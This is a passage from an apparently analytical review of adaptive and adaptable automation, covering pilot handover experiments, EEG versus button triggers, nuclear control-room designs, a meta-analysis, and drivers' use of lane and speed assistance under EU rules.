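| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
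| NASA-TLX workload rating afterwards (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Awareness: perceiving the current state (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Awareness: comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Awareness: projecting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
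| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Pilots did not report significantly more workload with the panel on either rating scale. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between the displays. Both were better with the panel, but Vogl and colleagues describe both as worse. They may have lost track of the reversed signs.

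The projection scores also contradict the text. The team concludes that pilots projected better without the panel, but the scores averaged about 0.63 with it and 0.29 without it. Reversed signs cannot explain this, because the team did not reverse the awareness scores. Swapping the table's column headings would make the multitasking, warning-light and projection scores fit the text, but comprehension would then be better with the panel, again contradicting the text.

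The overall test shows that the workload measures, taken together, differed between the two displays, but the direction of the difference depends on how the team combined them into a single score, which the report does not explain. The η² of .35 is therefore good evidence that the panel changed how pilots worked, but poor evidence that it made the work harder. The clearest sign of harm is the drop in comprehension from about 0.78 without the panel to 0.70 with it (*p* = .006), where the scores are consistent with the text.

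### What voluntary handovers improved

The evidence for voluntary handovers is more consistent. Average comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and the effect on comprehension (η² = .63) was even larger than the effect on overall awareness. One comprehension question was about which tasks had recently been automated, and a pilot who has just pressed the switch can answer that more easily. The result is therefore less surprising, but it is still useful because the crew of flight 1951 did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed.

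Pilots who controlled the handovers understood the situation better but were slightly less accurate about details such as which lights were on. Their score for perception of the current state was 0.56, compared with 0.64 with forced handovers (*p* = .020). Deciding about handovers may have taken some attention away from the lights and tanks.

The largest difference in task performance was on the radio task, where pilots averaged about 69 with voluntary handovers and 44 with forced ones (η² = .65). This is probably the most practical argument for voluntary handovers, but the team treated the score as a workload measure and gave it little weight in its recommendations. To answer a message, a pilot has to recognise the callsign and then set the radio, the channel and the frequency. A forced handover during these steps could easily cause an error, but the team did not analyse whether errors clustered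 around handovers.

Pilots' questionnaire ratings of the automation did not differ significantly between conditions, so the evidence on trust comes from where they looked. While the fuel task was automated, they spent about 26% of their viewing time on it in the forced sessions, compared with 13% in the voluntary sessions (*p* = .049). Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust. But pilots in the forced sessions could not take the task back from imperfect automation and might get it back at any moment, so watching it was a sensible way to prepare, however much they trusted the automation.

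Pilots relied on the automation for 6% and 14% of the time in the two forced conditions and for 15% and 9% in the two voluntary ones, with no significant difference. These figures do not support the team's further claim that forced handovers artificially inflated pilots' reliance on the automation.

### When explanations help

Vogl and colleagues think the panel hurt because it was one more thing to read under time pressure. A warning light went out after five seconds, and the circle drifted whenever the pilot stopped correcting it. A pilot who wanted to know why the system had taken the fuel task had to look away from both and interpret a graph. This could explain the drop in comprehension. The panel's extra settings, which gave pilots more decisions to make, may also have contributed. The experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the explanation.

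Explanations have helped more when people make one decision at a time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, a chart showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

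| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust rating (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All the differences were significant except the one for rejecting wrong advice. The chart left out anything the adviser had overlooked, so the students could have used it to find the error. But they were no better at catching mistakes. The chart mainly made them more inclined to agree, so their higher trust was only partly justified.

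The students had to compare scores to make their decision, and the chart saved them from doing this in their heads. The Army panel gave pilots information about the automation, which did not help them tune a radio or balance the fuel. This may be the most important difference between the two experiments, though they also differed in participants, number of tasks and kind of automation.

Most studies have found that explanations need not add to workload. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found an increase in only two. In one, the researchers blamed the extra text participants had to read. But 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, so the review is weaker evidence about professionals.

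Three of the experiments it covers, with licensed nuclear operators, suggest that where information about the automation appears matters. In two, the displays put information about what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, and operators reported lower workload. In the third, separate displays described automation that ran the whole plant. Workload did not change, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the process. The type of automation also differed, so either difference could be the cause, but the third arrangement is closer to the Army's separate panel.

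Other studies of demanding tasks have found that transparency or explanations had drawbacks or no benefit. Bond reports that participants working with autonomous systems became overwhelmed as transparency increased, while their performance and situation awareness stayed the same. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation did not help people identify a hostile ship more accurately. One reason the researchers suggest is that people needed working memory both to read the explanation and to keep track of earlier moves.

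One way to avoid this competition is to explain the automation before work begins. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told students which factors a ship-steering aid used, including the rules for avoiding collisions. These students followed the aid's advice more often and steered more safely than students in an earlier study. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation did not help. These results fit the Army team's advice to use explanations in training. However, the aid in the first experiment, unlike the one in the earlier study, used the collision rules, so part of the improvement may have come from advice that was easier to accept.

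Vogl and colleagues also recommend showing explanations on demand. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this with 161 students across two experiments. Given the choice, the students opened the fuller display on 41% of missions. In the first experiment, which asked about difficulty, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as harder. But they used the advice no more accurately than with either display fixed. Students rated their workload higher when they had to choose in the first experiment, but not in the second. Showing explanations on demand may still reduce clutter in a cockpit, but there is little evidence that people will ask for them when they would help most.

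The same paper pools six of the group's experiments on this task. On average, the fuller display led to more accurate use of the advice, faster decisions, lower workload, higher trust and, again, a greater tendency to agree. Hiding the automation's reasoning is therefore hard to accept as a general rule, especially when the Army's own scores are in doubt. The results better support a narrower rule of showing information that helps with the task, putting it where the person is already looking, and explaining the rest in training.

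### When a pilot cannot consent

Vogl and colleagues recommend "autonomy-by-consent", in which the crew start or confirm every handover except in an emergency. Their experiment supports this for ordinary changes in workload, but it does not test situations in which waiting for consent would be dangerous, because no delay in the simulation could cause an accident and every pilot was awake and able to answer.

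A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot approve a handover, and one absorbed in another problem may respond too late. Vogl and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler (2014) for the view that forced handovers can be a vital safety net in such cases. Systems that automatically recover an aircraft about to hit the ground must act without permission for the same reason. This is a more extreme form of the problem behind Rouse's objection to leaving changes to an overloaded user.

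An invented example shows how much depends on what is at stake. As before, let *p* be the probability that the person needs help, *B* the benefit of needed help and *C* the cost of unneeded help. Let *D* be the disruption when the system takes over without asking, *A* the attention that a prompt takes up, and *q* the share of needed help that the pilot approves in time. Suppose the pilot refuses all unneeded help. The expected values are then

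forced: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *D*

voluntary: *pqB* − *A*

and the voluntary handover is better when

*p*(1 − *q*)*B* < (1 − *p*)*C* + *D* − *A*

Take *p* = 0.4, *C* = 1, *D* = 0.5 and *A* = 0.2. In an ordinary busy period, where needed help is worth 4, asking is better as long as the pilot approves at least 44% of the needed help in time. If help would prevent a crash and is worth 100, the pilot would have to approve about 98% of it in time for asking to be better. A forced handover can therefore be the better choice even for a pilot who nearly always responds.

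The assumption that pilots refuse all unneeded help is optimistic. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents. Every descent contained a conflict, either within the air traffic control instruction or in how the automation proposed to carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the conflict lay in the automation's proposal. Pilots who can stop a mistake by withholding consent still need enough time and information to recognise it.

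This is a problem for the Army team's preferred combination of voluntary handovers and no explanation. A pilot who sees only a red switch can judge from their own workload whether they want help, but cannot check why the system is offering it. Knowing their workload may be enough to decide whether to hand over a fuel task, but it is not enough to approve a plan that could be wrong in ways they have not considered.

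The Army results also suggest that workload may be less even across pilots when a system asks before a handover. Under forced handovers, the average modelled workload was similar for all pilots, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.2 to 1.6 points around an average of about 23. Under voluntary handovers, the standard deviation was more than 8 points, so some pilots had much more to do than others. Those pilots may have judged correctly that they could cope, or they may have ignored or missed suggestions they needed. The team does not report how often pilots accepted suggestions or how quickly they responded, so *q* remains unknown.

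Vogl and colleagues allow forced takeovers to prevent a collision or loss of control, provided that the system gives a clear reason and the pilot can quickly regain control. But pilots have the least time to read a reason in an emergency, so it would have to be very short or come after the danger has passed. And if the system waits for consent before deciding that an emergency exists, it has to work out why a pilot has not answered. The pilot may be unconscious, busy, or deliberately leaving things as they are. Measuring the time left before a collision is more reliable than guessing why the pilot is silent, so a designer can use that time to set the point at which the system stops waiting and acts.

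An unconscious pilot needs the automation to take the controls, but handing a task back to that pilot could be fatal, so the argument for forced takeovers does not justify forced returns. In the Army experiment, the forced sessions both took tasks from pilots and returned them without warning, so the lower comprehension and radio scores could come from either change or both. In an emergency, a system could take a task without consent and still keep it until the pilot confirms they are ready to take it back.

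## Who should start the switch: an EEG trigger against a button

The Army pilots did better when they approved each handover, but the system still decided when to suggest one. In an adaptable system, the user decides when to switch. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues ran one experiment on each approach in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In the first, the system used EEG signals to switch a tracking task between person and machine. In the second, people pressed a button to automate the task. Performance with the two systems did not differ significantly, but people who used the button rated their workload about 25% higher.

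### The tasks and the EEG trigger

Undergraduates worked for three 15-minute periods on a version of the NASA program that the Army's simulation is derived from. They tracked a drifting circle, managed two fuel tanks and watched four gauges, all at once. Only the tracking task switched between manual and automatic control.

The gauges tested how well people watched automation that was always on. When a pointer strayed too far, a red light normally came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. If no light came on, the automation had failed, and the participant had ten seconds to press a key. The gauge automation failed in 10% of cases for the high-reliability group and 35% for the low-reliability group. These percentages don't measure the accuracy of the EEG trigger.

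Participants also filled in the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which uses questions about attitudes to common automated devices to measure how inclined people are to rely on automation without checking it. The experimenters split participants at the median score into high and low groups. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters blanked the screen after each period and asked for the readings on five extra displays. This tests only whether people noticed the current state.

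In the first experiment, software used four electrodes to calculate an engagement index:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is a share of the total strength of the EEG signal. A higher index is meant to indicate greater engagement. The software calculated the index over the latest 20 seconds, updated it every two seconds and compared it with the person's average during practice. The participant had to track by hand when engagement fell, and the automation took over when it rose. The aim was to keep engagement moderate, so the trigger was not designed to detect overload as such. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* warns that a credible measurement does not by itself identify a mental state, predict harm or justify intervening.

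### Partners who received the same switches

The EEG controlled the automation for half of the participants. Each of the others was "yoked" to someone in that half and received the same switches at the same moments, so both people in a pair had the same amount of automation and number of handovers. If matching the switches to a person's own brain signals helps, the EEG group should have done better than their partners.

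The second experiment used new participants and no electrodes. Half could press the space bar as often as they liked to automate tracking for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment. Each had a partner in the other half who received the same switches. The team excluded four people from each experiment who could not do the tasks adequately, which left 18 in each group.

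| | EEG group | Their partners | Button group | Their partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Gauge failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

None of the differences between the EEG group and their partners was significant. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

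Complacency did affect situation awareness. People who scored high on the questionnaire recalled about 55% of the readings, compared with 73% for those who scored low (*F*(1, 28) = 11.57, *p* = .002). The gap appeared among the partners but not in the EEG group (*F*(1, 28) = 6.80, *p* = .015 for the interaction). Bailey and colleagues conclude that the EEG system helped complacent people stay aware. However, their follow-up tests show only that complacent partners did worse than the less complacent people in both groups. They do not report a significant difference between complacent partners and complacent people in the EEG group, which would support the conclusion most directly. Each of these subgroups had only about nine people.

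Other experiments have given the EEG trigger more support. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one by Sebok and colleagues in which people with an EEG trigger tracked better and reported less workload than yoked partners. *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014) cites two more in which people with an engagement trigger performed better than their partners. Le Blanc and Oxstrand still advise against using EEG in nuclear control rooms for now, because the equipment is intrusive and the signals need intensive analysis.

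In the second experiment, the button group controlled the fuel tanks less accurately than their partners (*F*(1, 28) = 11.82, *p* = .002) and reported more workload (*F*(1, 28) = 6.53, *p* = .016). Both groups had the same automation at the same times, so being able to choose it left people worse off. Bailey and colleagues explain that choosing is an extra task, because people have to monitor their own performance and decide whether they need help.

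Within the button group, people who pressed more often tracked less accurately and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues think pressing the button distracted people from tracking, but those who found tracking hard would also have had more reason to press. The evidence is also weaker than the very small *p*-values suggest, because the tests count each of the 18 people three times.

In the second experiment, people monitoring the gauges caught 80% of failures when the automation was highly reliable and 91% when it was less reliable (*p* = .013), which is a familiar result.

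### What a comparison across two experiments can show

Only workload differed significantly between the EEG group and the button group (*F*(1, 32) = 8.68, *p* = .006). The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), also reports better awareness of the displays with EEG. That advantage is doubtful, because the longer version gives averages of 68% with EEG and 64% with the button, and the difference was not significant.

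The team did not assign people at random to the two experiments, so the groups may have differed from the start. Only one group wore electrodes. The groups probably also had different amounts of automation. Most people in the button group automated tracking for only about 7% of the time, whereas a system that switches around a person's own average EEG reading would probably do so for much longer. Any of these differences could have affected workload.

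The partners' ratings make such explanations less likely. Partners in the second experiment had no electrodes and as little automation as the button group, yet they rated their workload at 60.5, close to the 63.3 of partners in the first. The button group reported 13.0 points more workload than its partners, a larger difference than in the EEG group, which reported 4.7 points less than its own.

So the extra workload probably did come from having to choose, but its size depends on this particular button. Someone who wanted a minute of automatic tracking had to press six times. Suppose each press costs effort *k*, each second of automation saves effort *b*, and deciding whether to press costs *m* over the whole session. If a person presses *n* times and each press brings *T* seconds of help, the net benefit is

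*n*(*bT* − *k*) − *m*

If pressing the button takes as much effort as six seconds of tracking, ten seconds of help save only four seconds' worth of effort, while a minute of help from one press would save 54 seconds' worth. Partners receive the benefit *nbT* with neither *k* nor *m* subtracted. Bailey and colleagues suggest that longer periods, or letting people choose the length, might have worked better. Letting users keep the automation on until they turned it off would have been a fairer test of adaptable automation.

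### Switching under noise

Juergen Sauer led two experiments on this question, using loud noise as a stressor during a simulated process-control task. The sessions were longer than Bailey's 15-minute periods, and so closer to a shift in a control room. The first, *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (Sauer, Kao and colleagues, 2011), gave all 60 participants control over the level of automation. Some chose freely, some were prompted to choose and some had to choose. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Having to choose worked slightly better than the other two.

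*A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation* (Sauer, Kao and Wastell, 2012) then compared user control with two automatic triggers. Its 36 participants trained for three hours and were tested for four, in noise and in quiet. One group's automation changed in response to events, another's changed in response to the person's performance, and the third group changed it themselves.

No group performed clearly better than the others. People who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. The event trigger also let the system start the change but did not have this effect, so system control alone does not explain the strain.

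This experiment is more favorable to adaptable automation than Bailey's, since choosing did not bring the highest workload. The tasks may explain the difference. Tracking needs constant correction, so every decision about automation takes attention away from it, while process control usually leaves more time to think between actions. Sauer and colleagues describe the advantages they found as marginal, however. They add that an adaptable system may be easier to design because it needs no automatic trigger.

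### A meta-analysis of 35 studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which can reveal effects that small experiments miss. For the meta-analysis *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) searched for experiments from 2000 to 2025 that compared flexible automation with fixed automation or manual work. The search found 280 records, and 35 studies qualified.

Studies measure workload or performance on different scales, so Johnson converted their results to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size:

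*g* = (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9)) × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *N* is the total number of people, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages and *s* is the standard deviation. In Bailey's comparison, the EEG and button groups differed by 14.9 points of workload, with a standard deviation of 14.8 and 36 people, so *g* is just under 1. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Positive values in the table mean flexible automation did better, so the workload figure is a reduction in workload. The last column converts each *g* into the chance that a random person using flexible automation does better than a random person without it, assuming normally distributed scores.

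| Outcome | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety and handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not given | 61% |

These averages cannot show who should start the switch, because Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the system or the user changed the automation. Studies of a button and of an EEG trigger would both contribute to the same figure. The paper recorded which type each study used but gives no separate estimates. It also reports, again without figures, that triggers based on the user's state worked best and those based on performance worst. It suggests that performance triggers did poorly because operators may worry about "being taken over" when they falter. That would fit the anxiety Sauer and colleagues found, although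 neither paper shows that this was the cause.

Another problem is that Johnson's 0.50 comes from a comparison with fixed automation and manual work combined. O'Hara and Higgins point out that flexible automation tends to lower workload compared with manual work but may raise it compared with fixed automation. They also warn that an experiment with only a manual comparison can't separate the benefit of adapting the automation from the benefit of having any. The 0.50 could therefore be mostly an effect of having automation rather than of adapting it.

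The estimates also call for caution. Every one is a multiple of 0.05, and all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side, although outcomes based on different numbers of studies would normally have intervals of different widths. The results also omit the statistics promised in the method section on how much the studies disagreed, so an average of 0.35 could come from studies that mostly agreed or from a mixture of large gains and losses.

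Readers cannot easily check the calculation, because the 11-page conference paper does not list the 35 studies. Its reference list has only 22 entries, and several of those are reviews or theoretical works. The entry for Sauer's 2012 experiment links to the right article but gives the wrong co-authors, issue and pages. The link contains a ChatGPT tag, so a chatbot may have supplied the reference.

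The paper is weak evidence for the size of the benefit, so its figures are not reliable enough for a designer to use in a threshold calculation. The estimates could still be right, and the individual studies that Johnson describes make a modest benefit plausible.

### The case for leaving the choice to the user

Direct comparisons are more useful here than an average over both kinds of system. A 2021 review by Calhoun, summarised by the National Academies, found that adaptable automation generally did better than adaptive automation on workload, performance and users' preferences, though she noted that there were few studies. The advantage in performance and preference makes sense if people know things the system cannot measure. O'Hara and Higgins give the example of an operator who wants to do the next steps by hand because he or she knows that a piece of equipment is about to return from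 maintenance.

Other evidence casts doubt on the button's workload advantage. Both nuclear reviews describe an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues in which people supervised several uncrewed vehicles. Participants performed better and felt more confident when they changed the automation themselves than when their performance triggered the change, but their workload was higher. O'Hara and Higgins likewise conclude that operators prefer to control the changes but that doing so adds to their workload.

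The main objection to adaptable automation is still Rouse's, that overloaded people have little attention left to ask for help. They may also fail to notice that they are overloaded, as the Dutch naval officers' workload ratings suggested. Bailey's participants rarely used the button despite reporting high workload. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory also warns that systems the pilot starts risk misuse, disuse and over-reliance.

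In Sauer's 2011 experiment, people chose more automation when stressed by noise, which is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. But noise is easy to notice, while a gradual build-up of tasks may not be, and the noise may not have left people too busy to choose.

Designers can reduce the effort by letting a single command hand over a larger piece of work. In a "playbook" system, the user picks a ready-made plan, much as a sports team calls a play, and the automation carries out the steps. In the formula above, this makes the benefit of one press much larger. The National Academies cite studies in which this approach reduced workload, even in unpredictable conditions.

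In a related experiment by Shaw and colleagues, students controlled three drones. They performed best when they could choose among manual control, automatic scripts and full autonomy, and worse when full autonomy was not available. When the automation could not handle an event, they took over the affected part and automated more of the rest. But the version with the most choice also offered the most automation, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing.

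### When the system proposes and the person decides

As a compromise, the system can propose a change and let the person decide, as in the Army pilots' voluntary handover. The person no longer has to monitor their own workload, and the automation does not change without their knowledge. But they still have to evaluate the proposal, which can take more effort than the change saves.

In 1999, Kaber and Riley tested a system that used performance on a secondary task as its trigger. The computer's changes were mandatory for one group and suggestions for the other. According to Le Blanc and Oxstrand, both groups did better than people working manually, but the mandatory group did best. The group with suggestions also did worse on the secondary task, which Kaber and Riley attributed to the work of evaluating the suggestions.

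This is the opposite of what happened with the Army pilots, perhaps partly because the two kinds of suggestion require different amounts of thought. The pilots only had to decide whether they wanted help with a familiar task. Someone considering a change in the level of automation may have to work out what their new role would be. Suggestions are easier to accept when each concerns a single task and the person already knows what will change.

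Another version lets either the person or the system start a change, and lets the person override the system. Li and colleagues tried this in 2013 with students who operated a simulated robot arm, using poor performance as the trigger for automatic changes. O'Hara and Higgins report that this combination generally led to better performance and lower workload than either trigger alone, and that the students preferred it. The students also said that automatic changes sometimes confused them, so being able to override a change does not prevent the surprise.

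Inagaki and Sheridan, cited by O'Hara and Higgins, suggest that operators can accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. A designer could therefore let the system act alone when a person has missed something urgent, but require it to ask before it overrules a deliberate action.

### What the nuclear regulator's review found

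Nuclear plants are a demanding test of these ideas because operators may have to take over from automation after long periods of normal operation. O'Hara and Higgins wrote their review at Brookhaven National Laboratory to inform the regulator, but it is not regulatory guidance. They conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance but has mixed effects on workload and situation awareness.

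Several of the challenges they list appeared in earlier cases: unexpected changes, mode errors and inaccurate workload sensors. They add that a change in the automation can interrupt even people who expect it, and that the research gives little guidance on where to set thresholds or how long each arrangement should last.

The review found only one experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with its failures. People in that experiment detected about 66% more failures after a period of monitoring by hand. Most of the other studies used students and simplified desktop tasks, so their results may not apply to a trained crew in a full control room.

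The designs the review describes rely mainly on the operator to start changes. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, planned to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. When the authors visited in 2016, its design divided start-up into automated sequences, with an operator check before each new one. If the system detected that the boron concentration needed adjusting, it would recommend an action that the operator could accept, modify or reject. This keeps the operator involved, but 12 reactors could produce many recommendations at once, and the review reports no test of how well a crew would judge them under that load.

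Some changes in these designs happen without a request from the operators. When a NuScale reactor shuts down unexpectedly, its alarms go silent and the main display switches to information about the event, which removes distractions when the crew is likely to be busy. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic control of normal operations, but the system returns to manual if it detects an abnormal condition. This gives the crew more to do when they are likely to be busy, so operators who choose automation still have to be ready to take over.

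## Car systems that drivers switch off: lane and speed assistance

Most people in these experiments used an adaptive system for a few hours and could not turn it off, whereas car drivers have lane and speed assistance for years and usually can. Observers in the Washington, D.C., area found about half of lane systems switched off in 2016 but only 13% in 2023, after carmakers had made the alerts less annoying and the off switch harder to reach. Audible speed warnings were on in only 14% of the cars that had them, though many of the other drivers had probably never turned them on.

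Some lane systems steer briefly when the software infers that the driver has stopped paying attention. This is close to adaptive automation, although these systems do not measure workload. A speed warning takes over no task, so it is not strictly adaptive. It still has to detect when a driver needs help, and some drivers switch it off when it gets this wrong.

### How the systems detect a drift and a speed limit

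A lane assistance system uses a camera to track the car's position between the lane markings. If the car starts to cross a marking while the turn signal is off, the software treats the movement as unintended. A lane departure warning then beeps or vibrates the seat or steering wheel. Lane departure prevention also steers slightly, or brakes lightly on one side, to bring the car back. Many systems stop intervening if the driver turns the wheel firmly, because a drowsy or distracted driver is unlikely to do that.

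The turn signal is a weak clue to what the driver intends. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) point out in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* that drivers often change lanes without signalling, which sets off an alert. A driver who moves over without signalling to give a cyclist room may hear an alert or be steered back towards the cyclist.

A speed assistance system reads signs with a camera, looks up the limit on a digital map, or does both. It can misread a sign or use an outdated map. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, describes how Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, tested three cars. All three displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, and the testers saw readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. If the cruise control follows such a reading, the car may brake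 or accelerate sharply.

### How many systems observers found on

The best evidence of use comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its observers went to dealerships and checked the settings of cars brought in for service, so the results don't depend on what drivers remember or admit. They counted only lane systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, because if a system always comes back on, observers can't tell whether the driver had switched it off.

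IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports the first large count, and Cox and colleagues report the second.

| System | Year observed | Vehicles | Switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lane systems | 2016 | 983 | 51% |
| All lane systems | 2023 | 2,384 | 87% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2023 | 293 | 93% |
| Visual speed warning | 2023 | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 2023 | 763 | 14% |

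The rise in the share of lane systems switched on is partly due to which cars were sampled. Mazdas and Volvos made up 60% of the 2023 sample, and their drivers nearly always had the system on. Among the other four makes, 73% of systems were on, still well above the earlier 51%. The sample also came from a wealthy, mostly urban area, so the national figure could be different.

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes the decline to better designs and growing acceptance. One design change was to replace beeps with vibrations. In 2016, 54% of warning systems that vibrated were on, compared with 46% of those that beeped. In 2023, Hyundai and Kia still relied mainly on sound, and 62% of their lane systems were on, compared with 90% for the four makes that used vibration or offered it as an option. These makes differ in other ways, so the type of alert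 may not explain the whole gap.

Another change was to move the off switch from a button into a settings menu. Drivers had 93% of the menu-controlled systems on, compared with 81% of the button-controlled ones. After adjusting for make and other factors, Cox and colleagues estimate that a menu made a system 15% more likely to be on. But a menu doesn't make the assistance more useful, and some of the added use may come from drivers who dislike the system and have not found the setting. Among Mazdas, 99% of button-controlled systems were on, so an easy off switch does little to reduce use when drivers are content with the system.

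Cox and colleagues also found that drivers were 54% more likely to leave a lane system on if it could steer as well as warn. This estimate depends on only 22 cars with warnings alone, and the warning was on in all 12 Mazdas but only one of the 10 Hyundais. However, Ford drivers with both functions more often chose the warning alone (42%) than any setting with steering (35%).

The 14% figure for audible speed warnings probably reflects factory settings as well as drivers' choices, so the other 86% can't all be counted as having switched the warnings off. Nearly all of these cars were Mazdas or Volvos. According to a 2017 Mazda manual, the car came with the speed limit displayed and the warnings off, and 77% of the Mazdas in the study had that setting. Many of their owners probably never tried the sound. Of the 19 drivers whose Hyundais and Kias had the option, 16 had it on.

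### What drivers in Europe report

Newer European figures come from surveys, so they are weaker evidence of what drivers do. FIA's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a study for the international motoring federation, collected almost 13,500 responses. About 31% of drivers said they switched lane keeping off, compared with 13% for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other cars. Drivers also trusted lane keeping less (an average score of 2.80, against 3.76 for adaptive cruise control).

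One likely reason is that drivers turn on adaptive cruise control when they want it, while lane keeping acts when the software detects a need. Performance also matters, and drivers rated lane keeping worst on country roads and in bad weather, where it should improve safety most, according to the study.

Truck drivers show a similar pattern. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 drivers in which 56% turned lane keeping off. The trade publication trans.info describes the same 56% as drivers who do not use it regularly, a weaker claim. By comparison, 16% did not regularly use speed assistance and 5% did not regularly use emergency braking.

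### The EU rule on speed assistance

The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the car to display the speed limit and to either warn a driver who exceeds it or try to hold the car's speed down. A driver can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder.

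Drivers may switch off the whole system, or keep the display and switch off only the warning or speed control. Carmakers may also let them silence a single warning, or keep a flashing light without the sound. Whatever the driver chooses, the full system comes back on each time the car starts. Carmakers may limit this to starts after the driver's door has been opened, so that a brief stop does not undo the choice.

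The regulation's timing rules are meant to limit annoyance. If a carmaker uses a light followed by a sound or a vibrating pedal, the light must flash within 1.5 seconds, but the second warning comes later when the car is only slightly over the speed limit.

| Speed, compared with the limit the car has read | Delay before the sound or pedal warning |
|---|---|
| Any amount over | 6 seconds |
| 10% over | 5 seconds |
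| 20% over | 4 seconds |
| 30% over | 3 seconds |

The sound must stop within five seconds, even if the driver is still speeding. Carmakers may also allow a tolerance of up to 3% before warnings begin. That threshold is still much lower than many American drivers say they want. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% at 1 or 2 mph over.

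Switching the system back on at every start prevents one bad trip from leading to years of disuse, but a driver with an inaccurate system has to turn it off again before every trip. Whether the rule is reasonable therefore depends on how accurately cars read the speed limit.

The official test requires a car to identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance driven, and at least 80% on each of three types of road. The worst car Thatcham tested exceeded the 90% minimum, with 91.3%, but was right at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best car scored 98.4% by distance and 90.3% at changes.

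On a hypothetical 20-kilometre drive, the limit changes ten times, and after three of the changes the car displays the wrong limit for 500 metres each time. The display is wrong for 1.5 kilometres in total, so the car scores 92.5% by distance but only 70% at the changes. The second figure probably better reflects what drivers notice, because they look at the display or hear a warning when the limit changes. Thatcham's engineers say such errors lead people to switch the system off, which is plausible, but a test of three cars did not measure that.

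The regulation also requires carmakers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system on and off. National authorities had to pass these figures to the Commission every six months from July 2024 to July 2026. The figures can show whether drivers switch the system off after starting the car, which a dealership count cannot show for systems that turn back on at every start.

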